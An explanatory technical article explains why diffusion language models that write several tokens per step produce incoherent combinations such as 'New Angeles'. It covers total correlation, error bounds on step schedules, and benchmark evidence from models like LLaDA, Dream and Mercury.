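# Parallel decoding in diffusion language models: why it produces incoherent text and how coherence is restored

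## How a diffusion language model writes text

A diffusion language model starts with a string of blanks or random words and turns it into text over several steps, predicting all positions at each step. Most chatbots run on autoregressive (AR) models, which write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model can write two or more tokens in the same step, which is called parallel decoding and makes it fast. However, the model chooses each of these tokens without conditioning on the others, so it can produce text whose parts are each plausible but do not fit together, from a garbled name to an answer that contradicts its own working. Researchers have tried many ways to restore coherence, including better rules for choosing which tokens to write together and methods that let the model rewrite its own output. Any loss of speed matters as much as the gain in coherence, because a diffusion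 model that writes one token per step has lost its main advantage.

### Autoregressive generation

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It can be a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model picks its tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an open diffusion model with a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens.

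What a language model learns is a joint distribution, the probability of every combination of tokens. An AR model represents it through the chain rule. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens,

$$p(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} p(x^k \mid x^{<k}),$$

where $x^{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before position $k$. The chain rule holds exactly for every joint distribution. To generate text, the model runs its network to get a distribution for the next token, draws a token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats. Each run of the network is called a forward pass, so generating 500 tokens takes 500 passes, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

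Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, explains why this design became the norm. Every step is the same task, predicting a token from those before it, so the model can use one set of weights for all positions. Although the model generates tokens one at a time, the Transformer, the standard network architecture for language, can learn from all positions of a training text at once.

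### Masking and the training loss

Diffusion models were first used to generate images. They learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to a picture. This method is hard to apply to text because there is nothing halfway between two words. As Dieleman recounts, the first attempts in 2021 used discrete corruption, while many papers in 2022 represented tokens as continuous vectors and added Gaussian noise to them. After 2023 almost all new work was discrete, though the continuous approach has been returning in 2026.

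The most common discrete method is masked diffusion, which adds noise by replacing tokens with a mask symbol. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Arriola et al., 2024) helped establish the method by showing that it performed better than earlier work had suggested and by deriving a simpler training objective.

LLaDA's training follows this pattern. For each training text $x_0$ the procedure draws a noise level $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token independently with probability $t$. At $t = 0.1$ about one token in ten is missing, and at $t = 1$ nothing is left. The network receives the damaged text $x_t$ and gives, for every masked position, a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Unlike an AR network, it can use visible tokens on both sides of a gap. The loss is

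$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in S} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of masked positions in $x_t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training texts, noise levels and random choices of masks. Each term is a cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the token that really stood there. The factor $1/t$ compensates for the smaller number of masks in lightly damaged texts. Nie and colleagues stress that the varying noise level separates their model from older masked language models such as BERT, which hide a fixed share of the tokens. With $t$ ranging over the whole interval, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so the network learns a proper generative model and not only a way of filling occasional gaps.

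The sum in the loss has a separate term for each position, so the network learns a marginal for the token at each masked position, which is the distribution of that token alone, given the visible text. No term measures whether the predictions at two masked positions agree.

### The generation loop

Generation runs the corruption backwards. The model starts from the prompt, followed by a response that consists only of masks, and then goes through a loop:

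1. Predict a distribution for every masked position, in one forward pass, and take a provisional token from each.
2. Choose some of these positions.
3. Commit their tokens, that is, fix them so that later steps condition on them.
4. Return the other positions to masks and repeat until none remain.

The user sets the number of steps. When LLaDA moves from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it keeps on average a fraction $(t-s)/t$ of its provisional tokens and turns the rest back into masks. With evenly spaced steps, this adds about the same number of new tokens each time. In theory LLaDA should choose which tokens to keep at random, but Nie and colleagues often keep the predictions with the highest confidence, meaning the probability that the model gives to its most likely token at a position. They call this "low-confidence remasking", although it only masks provisional tokens. Remasking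 in the stricter sense turns a token kept at an earlier step back into a mask, which LLaDA's loop never does.

The length of the response is also fixed at the start. LLaDA handles shorter answers by writing end-of-text tokens into the leftover positions, but its fine-tuned version produced far too many of them when it chose tokens by confidence alone. Nie and colleagues therefore divided the response into blocks of consecutive positions, and the model completes each block before starting the next. Generating blocks from left to right while decoding in parallel within each one is called semi-autoregressive generation.

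### One sentence in eight steps and in two

The table shows one way the loop could write the sentence "The ferry leaves Oslo at noon every day", first at one token per step, then at four. Each word counts as one token.

| Forward pass | Eight steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | The ferry leaves ▢ at ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 2 | The ferry ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | The ferry leaves Oslo at noon every day |
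| 3 | The ferry leaves ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | |
| 4 | The ferry leaves ▢ at ▢ ▢ ▢ | |
| 5 | The ferry leaves Oslo at ▢ ▢ ▢ | |
| 6 | The ferry leaves Oslo at ▢ every ▢ | |
| 7 | The ferry leaves Oslo at noon every ▢ | |
| 8 | The ferry leaves Oslo at noon every day | |

With eight steps, the word "noon" is already in the network's input when it predicts the last token, so "day" is an easy choice. Every choice depends on all the earlier ones, so the procedure is the chain rule with the positions in an order other than left to right. Training prepares the network for this because the masked loss, as Nie and colleagues point out, is equivalent to the loss of an AR model that learns to write in every possible order.

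With two steps, the model picks "noon" and "day" in the same pass, from an input that contains neither. If ferries in the training data leave both "at noon every day" and "at midnight every night", nothing in that pass prevents "noon every night". Write $A$ for the four positions of the first step and $B$ for the four of the second. The model draws its text from

$$\prod_{i\in A} p(x^i)\;\prod_{j\in B} p(x^j \mid x_A),$$

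in which the tokens of $B$ depend on those of $A$ but not on one another. Eight tokens form 28 pairs. Decoding in eight steps lets one token of each pair depend on the other. Decoding in two steps does so for 16 pairs and leaves out the 12 that fall within a single step. The error that comes from this omission is the factorization error.

*DSL-LLaDA* (2026) describes another weakness of the masked loop. Because the model is imperfect, it sometimes commits a wrong token, and it cannot correct that token afterwards. This can happen even with one token per step, but parallel decoding makes it more harmful because tokens that clash with each other are also permanent.

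### Uniform-state diffusion

Uniform-state diffusion uses random tokens in place of masks. Training corrupts a text by replacing some of its tokens with others from the vocabulary, and generation starts from a string of random tokens. Because no symbol marks the unfinished positions, the network predicts every position again at each step, and any token can still change. Later steps can therefore correct tokens that were chosen in the same step but don't fit together.

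Lobov (2026), in *RES*, measured how much tokens' freedom to change after being accepted affects accuracy in DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026. Its sampler accepts tokens under a limit on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about them, and a looser limit lets it accept more tokens at once. Loosening the limit reduced average accuracy from 73% to 20% when Lobov froze tokens as soon as the sampler accepted them, but accuracy stayed near 70% when tokens were free to change.

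Masked diffusion dominates research. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes this largely to its good scores on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The paper also found that perplexity is a poor way to compare models from different diffusion families, because a model with a worse score can be the better choice if it generates faster.

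### Why write in parallel, and how to measure the gain

An AR model that serves a single user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To produce one token, the chip has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, which is 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, but it performs only about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Current AI chips can do hundreds of operations in the time they need to fetch one byte, so memory traffic limits the speed. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes decoding steps as constrained by memory bandwidth, and parallel methods as a way to do more computation in each step. If one reading of the weights yields four tokens, the extra arithmetic takes little additional time. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because it can use each weight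 it fetches for all their requests.

The simplest measure of how much computation decoding takes is the number of forward passes, also called the number of function evaluations (NFE). Dividing the number of tokens in the text by the NFE gives the tokens per forward pass, which is 1 if the ferry sentence is written in eight steps and 4 if it is written in two. Ordinary AR decoding always produces one token per pass. DiffusionGemma averages around 20 (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). Lobov used a different sampler to raise the figure on seven benchmarks from 19.3 to 25.5, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.8%.

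Some forward passes require more computation than others. An AR model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache and computes only the newest position, whereas LLaDA in its original form cannot use such a cache and recomputes every position in each pass. A diffusion model that produces four tokens per forward pass may therefore be much less than four times as fast as an AR model. Tokens per second on a specified chip is a better measure of speed for users, although it also depends on the hardware and the quality of the software. Thakoor reports roughly 1,500 tokens per second for DiffusionGemma on a single Nvidia H100.

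### Diffusion models in late 2026

The most prominent commercial diffusion model is Mercury 3, which the Californian company Inception released on October 19, 2026. *Diffusion at Scale*, Inception's launch announcement, gives a speed of 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips. It reports that Mercury 3 runs four to eight times faster than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and outperforms them across a range of benchmarks. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, made a slightly weaker claim in his interview with Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, where he called the model "comparable" to those two. Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, released in February 2025, though Inception does not disclose its parameter count. Diffusion models have thus reached the level of the leading laboratories'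 small models, but not their largest ones.

AR models have also started using the technique. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, an AR model with a small set of added diffusion weights that draw several tokens at once from the AR distribution. Uno runs up to three times as fast as its base AR model, with no loss of quality. The 8-billion-parameter version beat both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every tool-use, coding and long-context reasoning benchmark tested. The comparison predates Mercury 3, but it suggests that pure diffusion models still sacrifice quality for speed.

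Most experiments on parallel decoding use two open masked diffusion models from 2025 rather than Mercury or Uno. One is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, it roughly matched Meta's LLaMA3 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (65.9 against 65.4). It did much better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems (70.7 against 53.1), and worse on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks (38.2 against 47.4).

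The other is Dream, with 7 billion parameters. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of an AR model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and needed only 580 billion more tokens to turn it into a diffusion model. Dream scored slightly below Qwen2.5 on MMLU (69.5 against 71.9) but far higher on Sudoku puzzles (81.0 against 21.0), plausibly because it can fill positions in any order. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so effects measured in them may differ in size in a system like Mercury 3. But both use the loss and the loop described above, in which a token never changes once it is filled in, so they show the consequences of parallel decoding in a fairly pure form.

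## Why tokens written in the same step can contradict each other

A diffusion language model can write contradictory tokens in the same step even if it fully minimizes its training loss, because that loss scores each masked position separately.

### Two correct marginals and a wrong name

Suppose a sentence ends in two masks, "She flew to ▢ ▢", and that in the training data these positions hold "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A perfectly trained network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each at the second. Drawing both words in the same step means drawing them independently, which can produce "New Angeles" or "Los York".

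| Words | Probability in the data | Probability when one step writes both |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 |

Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) use the same two cities in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* to show that half of the outputs are wrong even though both marginals are correct. Writing the words in two steps avoids the error, because "York" gets a probability of 1 once "New" is in place.

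Entropy gives a way to measure what the sampler has lost. For a token $X$ it is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, which comes to one bit for a fair coin. The two words have one bit each when considered separately, two bits in all. But the pair has only two possible values, so its joint entropy is a single bit. The difference is the total correlation. For a set $R$ of positions written together, given the visible text $c$, it is

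$$\mathrm{TC}(X_R \mid c) = \sum_{i\in R} H(X_i \mid c) - H(X_R \mid c).$$

For the two cities this gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. The total correlation is zero exactly when the tokens are independent given the visible text, which is the only case where drawing them separately gives the same distribution as drawing them jointly.

The chance of getting every name right falls quickly as the model writes more tokens at once. If a text contains ten such pairs, independent of one another, and the model writes all twenty words in one step, each name is correct with probability one half. The chance that all ten are correct is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The total correlation is now 10 bits.

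### Taking the most likely word does not help

Many decoders take the most likely token at each position instead of drawing one at random. This makes the output more predictable, but it can also make an occasional error certain. Suppose the two blanks hold "Harry Potter" with probability 0.35, "Harry Styles" with 0.25 and "Star Wars" with 0.40. The most likely token at the first position is "Harry", with $0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60$. At the second position it is "Wars", with 0.40 against 0.35 for "Potter". The decoder therefore always writes "Harry Wars", which never occurs in the data. Random draws from the same marginals would produce an impossible pair 48% of the time.

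In a toy experiment in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026), the prompt offered only Harry Potter and Star Wars, but the most likely output was "Harry Wars". With exact marginals over just those two titles, the likelier title would supply the most likely word at both positions. The model must have misjudged a marginal or given some probability to other continuations, like "Harry Styles" in the example above.

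### The two parts of a step's error

The usual measure of how far a sampler's distribution $q$ lies from the true distribution $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the city example, each real name has probability 1/2 in the data but 1/4 under the sampler. The ratio is 2 for both names, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the divergence is one bit, which equals the total correlation.

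Webb, Shidani and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion*, a paper from Apple, show how the two quantities are related in general. Let $p_i$ be the true marginal at position $i$ and $\pi_i$ the distribution that the network predicts there, both given the visible text. For any combination of tokens $x_R$, multiplying and dividing by the product of the true marginals gives

$$\log_2\frac{p(x_R)}{\prod_i \pi_i(x_i)} = \log_2\frac{p(x_R)}{\prod_i p_i(x_i)} + \sum_{i\in R}\log_2\frac{p_i(x_i)}{\pi_i(x_i)}.$$

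The next move is to average both sides over the true distribution. The average of $-\log_2 p_i(x_i)$ is the entropy of position $i$, and the average of $\log_2 p(x_R)$ is minus the joint entropy, so the first term on the right becomes the total correlation. Each remaining term involves only one position and becomes the divergence between its true and predicted marginals. The result is

$$D\Big(p(x_R)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i\in R}\pi_i\Big) = \mathrm{TC}(X_R) + \sum_{i\in R} D(p_i\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

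The left side is the step's factorization error. Neither part on the right can be negative, so the error is at least the total correlation, and equals it only if every predicted marginal is exact.

Training reduces only the per-position errors. The average cross-entropy at position $i$ is $H(X_i) + D(p_i\,\|\,\pi_i)$, so a network that lowers its loss brings $\pi_i$ closer to $p_i$. The total correlation depends only on the data and on which positions the sampler groups together, so a larger network or longer training on the same data does not change it. For example, if an undertrained network gives "New" and "York" probabilities of 0.6 each instead of 0.5, the factorization error is about 1.06 bits, and perfect training would reduce it only to the total correlation of 1 bit.

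That undertrained network garbles the name slightly less often, 48% of the time instead of 50%, because it is biased towards the same city at both positions. A network that always wrote "New York" would never garble it, although its divergence from the data would be infinite. Matching the data and writing coherently are therefore different goals, and a system can become more coherent by producing less varied text.

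Errors also add up across steps. Webb and colleagues prove that the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the errors of its steps, each averaged over correct earlier tokens, so a later step cannot cancel an earlier step's error. The proof covers masked models that write each position once, in an order that is either fixed in advance or determined by the predicted distributions. It does not cover decoders that rank positions by the probability of a token they have just drawn, or models that rewrite tokens.

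### The precedent in machine translation

The problem appeared before diffusion language models, in a translation model that wrote all the words of a sentence in one pass. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues introduced that model in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They called its main weakness the "multimodality problem", meaning that it mixes different correct translations of the same sentence. For example, "Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke", "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". If a model can produce either of the last two and chooses each word separately, it can also produce "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". Gu and colleagues compared the model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others have chosen.

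As one remedy, Gu and colleagues had the model first predict how many German words each English word would produce, then used these numbers to guide all positions at once. This narrowed the choice of translation but didn't settle it, since "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" have the same numbers. They therefore also used knowledge distillation, in which they trained an AR model, had it translate the training sentences, and trained the parallel model on those translations instead of the human ones. An AR model that always outputs its top-ranked translation renders "Thank you" the same way every time, so the parallel model is trained on only one version and doesn't learn to mix two.

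Distillation lowers the total correlation by replacing the original translations in the training data with the teacher's, but these are less varied and somewhat worse. The complete system cut the delay by about a factor of ten and scored as little as 2.0 points below its teacher on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Later systems continued to use distillation for the same purpose, according to *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022). Unlike these early systems, masked diffusion models spread the work over several passes.

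### Unusual combinations and impossible ones

Tokens that depend on each other can still make sense together when a model writes them in the same step. Suppose diners order fish or steak equally often, and 80% of each group choose the usual wine, white with fish and red with steak. The total correlation between dish and wine is about 0.28 bits. A model that writes both words in one step pairs red wine with fish too often, but some diners do order that, so the sentence still makes sense.

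"New Angeles" is worse because it is impossible under the data distribution. Webb and colleagues call a set of positions entangled if tokens that are each possible at their own positions can be impossible together. In symbols, some $x_R$ has $p(x_i \mid c) > 0$ for every $i$ in $R$, but $p(x_R \mid c) = 0$. A step that writes an entangled set using exact marginals gives some impossible text a positive probability. Every entangled set is dependent, but a dependent set need not be entangled, as the dish and wine example shows. Entanglement also depends on the context. Once "New" is in the text, only one word can follow, so exact marginals no longer allow an impossible pair.

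Tokens can be entangled even when every pair of them is almost independent. To study this exactly, Webb and colleagues invented a task called ScanAndAdd, in which each text contains nine random digits, ten commands and an answer. Each command either moves a reading head one digit to the right or adds the current digit to a running total, and exactly two of the ten commands are additions. Any two command positions are almost independent, with a total correlation of 0.0099 bits. Any three are entangled, since each could be an addition but all three could not. For all ten the total correlation is 1.727 bits, and drawing each command separately from its exact marginal should give the wrong number of additions 69.8% of the time. When a trained model wrote all ten commands in one step, the number was wrong in 70.3% and 70.7% of samples in two tests. Since these rates are so close to the rate for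 exact marginals, better training could hardly have helped.

The total correlation does not measure whether the wrong combinations that parallel decoding produces are rare or impossible in the true distribution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* with blocks of eight bits. In each block, one bit records whether the other seven contain an odd or even number of ones. They sampled the bits independently from their exact marginals and varied how often the true distribution itself breaks this rule. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ stayed at about 11 to 13 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The reverse divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$, which averages over the generated texts instead of the true ones, rose above 70 nats as violations became almost impossible in the true distribution. At that point, nearly half of the generated blocks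 broke the rule. Generated text can therefore break rules often even when the factorization error is moderate, so it is useful to count the violations as well.

Natural text contains plenty of dependence between tokens. Asadov and colleagues estimated the total correlation for blocks of four neighbouring positions in LLaDA and in Dream-Coder, a programming model from the Dream family. They took the marginal entropies from one forward pass. To estimate the joint entropy, they revealed the block one token at a time, summed the entropies at each step, and averaged the sums over 64 random orders. With text visible on both sides of the block, the total correlation averaged 1.70 bits for the base version of Dream-Coder and 1.78 bits for the base version of LLaDA. With everything from the block onwards still masked, the averages were 4.90 and 5.47 bits. On prose, these estimates tend to be somewhat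 lower than the true total correlation. However, a decoder had not selected these blocks as safe to write together, so a careful decoder should lose less information per step.

### Three causes of incoherent text

Dependence between tokens written in the same step is one of several reasons why a diffusion model's text may be incoherent. The marginals may also be inaccurate, so that the network gives too much probability to a wrong word, which happens in AR models too. A model that can fill positions in any order may also commit to a conclusion before the steps that support it. For example, it may write the final answer to a calculation early and then have to produce working that leads to that answer.

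ScanAndAdd shows how much the order of writing matters. Webb and colleagues had the same model write the digits, the commands and the answer one position at a time, apart from some fixed markers. The text was correct 98.9% of the time when the answer was written last, but only 20.9% of the time when it was written between the digits and the commands. Parallel decoding cannot explain the gap, because the model wrote one token per step in both orders.

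The chain rule holds for any order, so both orders would work equally well if every prediction were exact. But some predictions are much harder to learn than others. The network only has to add two digits if the answer comes last, but if the answer comes first, it has to find commands that select digits with the right sum. A small mistake can then leave it with an answer that no remaining choice of commands can produce. Committing to a conclusion too early therefore causes errors because the network has to rely on its least accurate marginals.

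Ten-digit addition gives similar evidence. Carries pass from right to left, so the last digit of the sum is easy to predict and the first depends on all the others. Zhang and colleagues found that digit order hardly mattered for AR models that had nearly mastered the task, but mattered more for less accurate ones. They also tested LLaDA, which scored 87% to 94% when it wrote the sum from right to left and 69% to 84% from left to right.

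| Cause | With exact marginals | At one token per step | Coherence most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence among tokens written together | Remains | Disappears | Local |
| Inaccurate marginals | Disappears | Remains | Local or global |
| Conclusion committed before its working | Harmless at one token per step | Remains | Global |

Writing several tokens in the same step mainly threatens local coherence, the agreement between nearby tokens, because the words of a name or the parts of a line of code depend strongly on each other. It can also damage global coherence, the agreement between distant parts of a text, if one step writes both an answer and a figure from the working. Committing to a conclusion too early typically damages global coherence as well. Each line may read well while the stated answer contradicts the calculation. Writing one token per step prevents garbled names but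 not premature answers. Preventing those requires writing the tokens in a better order.

### How many steps are enough

If one step is too few and one token per step is too slow, it would help to know how the error falls in between. Chen, Cong and Li (2025), in *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, give an exact formula for a sampler that has exact marginals and picks positions at random. It rests on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing some tokens reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $Z_j$ be the average mutual information between a random token and $j-1$ other random tokens. It starts at $Z_1 = 0$ and never falls as $j$ grows. If $N_t$ tokens are in place before step $t$, and that step writes $s_t$ more, the expected error of the whole text is

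$$\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{s_t}\big(Z_{N_t+j} - Z_{N_t+1}\big).$$

When the model writes a step's tokens in parallel, it can base each one only on the $N_t$ tokens that were there when the step began. Writing them one at a time would let it base the $j$-th token on all $N_t + j - 1$ tokens written before it. The formula adds up the information missing from each token's prediction as a result.

In the text with ten city names, a word's uncertainty stays the same until its partner is visible, then drops to zero, so $Z_j = (j-1)/19$ bits. The table compares the exact error with an earlier upper bound from *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models* (Li and Cai, 2025).

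| Steps | Words per step | Exact error (bits) | Li and Cai's bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 31 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.74 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Li and Cai showed that with $T$ steps of similar size, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} I(X_i; X_{-i}),$$

plus a separate term for imperfect training. Here $I(X_i; X_{-i})$ is the mutual information between a token and all the others. Halving this part of the bound takes about twice as many steps. They also proved a matching lower bound, up to constant factors, so no analysis can improve much on this rate for texts in general.

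Chen and colleagues found that some kinds of text need far fewer steps than Li and Cai's bound suggests. Their result uses the total correlation of the whole text and a companion quantity, the dual total correlation,

$$\mathrm{DTC} = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_i H(X_i \mid X_{-i}),$$

which subtracts from the entropy of the text whatever uncertainty each token keeps when all the others are known. For a text of $n$ tokens and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, there is a schedule with at most

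$$2 + (1+\log n)\big(1+\lceil \mathrm{TC}/\varepsilon\rceil\big)$$

steps, and the same holds with DTC in place of TC. The sampler can use whichever of the two is smaller, whereas the sum in Li and Cai's bound equals TC and DTC added together.

Two extreme texts of 1,000 bits illustrate total correlation and dual total correlation. If every bit is a copy of the same coin toss, the total correlation is 999 bits and the dual total correlation is one bit. Any single bit determines the rest, so the sampler should start with small steps and then write everything else at once. If instead the bits are random except that the number of ones must be even, the total correlation is one bit and the dual total correlation is 999. Almost all the bits can be chosen freely, so the sampler should save its small steps for the end. In both cases, roughly twenty steps keep the error below one bit. Popular schedules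 such as the cosine schedule start with small steps and enlarge them, which suits text whose first few tokens determine much of what follows.

These schedules require an estimate of TC or DTC. In *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, Wu and Cai (2026) modified the DTC-based schedule so that it needs only the length $L$ and the number of steps $T$. Its error is at most $6\log(eL)\,\mathrm{DTC}/T$, provided $T$ is not too small compared with $\log L$. They then added the error from learning the marginals from a finite set of training texts, which extra steps cannot remove.

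Chen and colleagues proved that no sampler can, in general, find the best schedule for a given text distribution without using about as many forward passes as there are tokens. Their proof uses error-correcting codes, in which the tokens look completely random until a certain number are visible, after which the visible tokens determine all the others. A sampler that does not know this number in advance needs many forward passes to find it. For practical use, they suggest trying several schedules and checking at what point the output becomes coherent.

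How much these results help with ordinary language depends on how fast TC and DTC grow with the length of the text. If each new paragraph brings its own names, phrases and cross-references, both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Under Li and Cai's bound, the number of steps can then stay the same for any length if the permitted error per token is fixed, but it has to grow with the text if the permitted error for the whole text is fixed.

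Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this contrast in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*. They measured token-level quality by perplexity, which averages over the tokens of a text, and whole-text quality by the sequence error rate, the probability that the model generates a sequence that the true language does not allow. A single impossible combination of tokens makes the whole sequence count as wrong. Even if each token independently had only a 0.1% chance of introducing such an error, about 39% of 500-token texts would contain at least one.

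Feng and colleagues proved that a masked diffusion model can come close to the best possible perplexity on n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the few before it. The number of steps this takes does not depend on the length of the sequence. They also proved a negative result for hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states produces the tokens. They constructed one with a vocabulary of 16 symbols for which more than half of the generated sequences are wrong if the number of steps is only a certain small fraction of the length. Generating accurate sequences of this language therefore requires steps in proportion to their length, which removes most of the speed advantage.

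Experiments on artificial languages, with texts of up to 512 tokens, agreed with both theorems. About 64 steps gave a perplexity similar to that of an AR model of the same size, and generation was 1.57 times as fast. The sequence error rate fell much more slowly, and even with 2,048 steps it did not reach the AR models' rate of zero. This sampler picks the step for each token at random, so some tokens can share a step even when there are more steps than tokens. With 2,048 steps, about 64 pairs of tokens in a 512-token text would still do so.

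The negative theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that one difficult language exists but does not establish how typical that language is. The sequence error rate is also too strict a standard for some tasks, which can tolerate an occasional odd phrase. Perhaps most importantly, Feng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues analyse samplers that choose positions at random. For the ten city names, two steps with randomly chosen positions leave an expected error of 4.74 bits. A sampler that wrote the first word of every name in one step and the second words in the next would have zero error in the same number of steps.

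## How much quality parallel decoding costs

How much parallel decoding reduces quality depends heavily on the task. When decoding several tokens per step, the same model can copy a list of names with no loss of quality but fail completely at shuffling it. Most of the evidence comes from small open models from 2025.

### Easy tasks that fail in parallel

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 17 short tasks, most of them trivial for people. In ten tasks, the model gets a list of customers waiting in line and has to copy, sort, reverse or shuffle it, or insert, remove or replace a name at either a stated or a random position. In five others, it has to write a summary, a paraphrase, or a sentence that contains four given words, with the sentence task set at three levels of difficulty. The last two are 4×4 puzzles, Sudoku and the Latin square, a grid in which no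 symbol repeats in a row or column.

Some of these tasks look alike but differ in total correlation. If the prompt says which person to replace, only one answer is correct, so the prompt determines every token and the total correlation is zero. If the model may choose the person, a list of $n$ names has $n$ correct answers, and exactly one name must change. Suppose each name is a single token. At every position, the old name then has probability $(n-1)/n$. A decoder that writes the whole list at once and takes the likeliest token everywhere keeps all the old names, so it always fails. A decoder that samples makes exactly one replacement with probability

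$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{n-1},$$

which approaches 37% for long lists.

Shuffling is harder still because the model must not use any name twice. With six names, the chance of a valid list is 100% at one name per step, 31% at two, 12% at three and 1.5% if the model writes all six at once. Filling the positions where the model is most confident first doesn't help, since every remaining name is equally likely at every open position. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on such lists, its accuracy followed the formulas behind these percentages.

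The full benchmark covered LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, Dream, the programming model DiffuCoder, the original Mercury and six autoregressive models. It compared static decoding rules, which commit a fixed number of tokens per step, with adaptive ones, most of which commit every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The static rules chose positions at random, from left to right, or by how certain the model was.

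With lists of three to six names, LLaDA 1.5 replaced a random person almost perfectly at one token per step, but its accuracy fell quickly under every rule as parallelism increased. When the prompt stated which position to replace, the model succeeded less than half the time even at one token per step, but parallel decoding reduced its accuracy little further. Its accuracy at shuffling the list fell from near-perfect to zero. In the writing tasks, almost every text was grammatical at one token per step. As parallelism increased, grammar worsened slowly for paraphrases and fastest for sentences that had to connect unrelated words, because the prompt constrains those sentences the least.

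Decoding just two tokens per step produced errors resembling "New Angeles". When asked to shuffle a list with Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, LLaDA 1.5 returned "Jessica Lopez" and "Tyler Martin". Two-token decoding also produced "she drinks drinks after dinner" and "an disrespectful student".

The table gives scores on a harder version with 15 names. The open diffusion models wrote two tokens per step, while Mercury set its own parallelism.

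| Model | Reverse (%) | Shuffle (%) | Grammatical sentence from unrelated words (%) | Latin square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 97 | 21 | 73 | 36 |
| Dream | 91 | 87 | 56 | 35 |
| Mercury (2025) | 100 | 92 | 99 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (AR) | 65 | 85 | 98 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (AR) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (AR) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

Llama, an AR model, scored only 24% on Latin squares, so not every low score is due to parallel decoding. Mercury's results on lists of names are stronger evidence of its effect. As the lists grew from 5 to 20 names, Mercury still reversed them almost perfectly but failed more and more often to shuffle them, although shuffling is the easier task for AR models.

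Fine-tuning helped distinguish errors caused by dependence between tokens from those caused by the model's other weaknesses. After training on 20,000 examples per task, LLaDA 1.5 replaced the person at a stated position almost perfectly, even when decoding in parallel. It also became near-perfect at shuffling when it decoded one token at a time, but parallel decoding still ruined the result. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more robust but required eight times as many output tokens.

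Adaptive rules lost less accuracy than static ones at the same speed, but they were far from the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy. Kang and colleagues estimated that limit by choosing, for each prompt, the loosest threshold that still gave the best result, which was much faster at comparable accuracy. A real decoder can't do this because it would need to know the correct answer, but the estimate shows how much speed is lost by using one threshold for all prompts.

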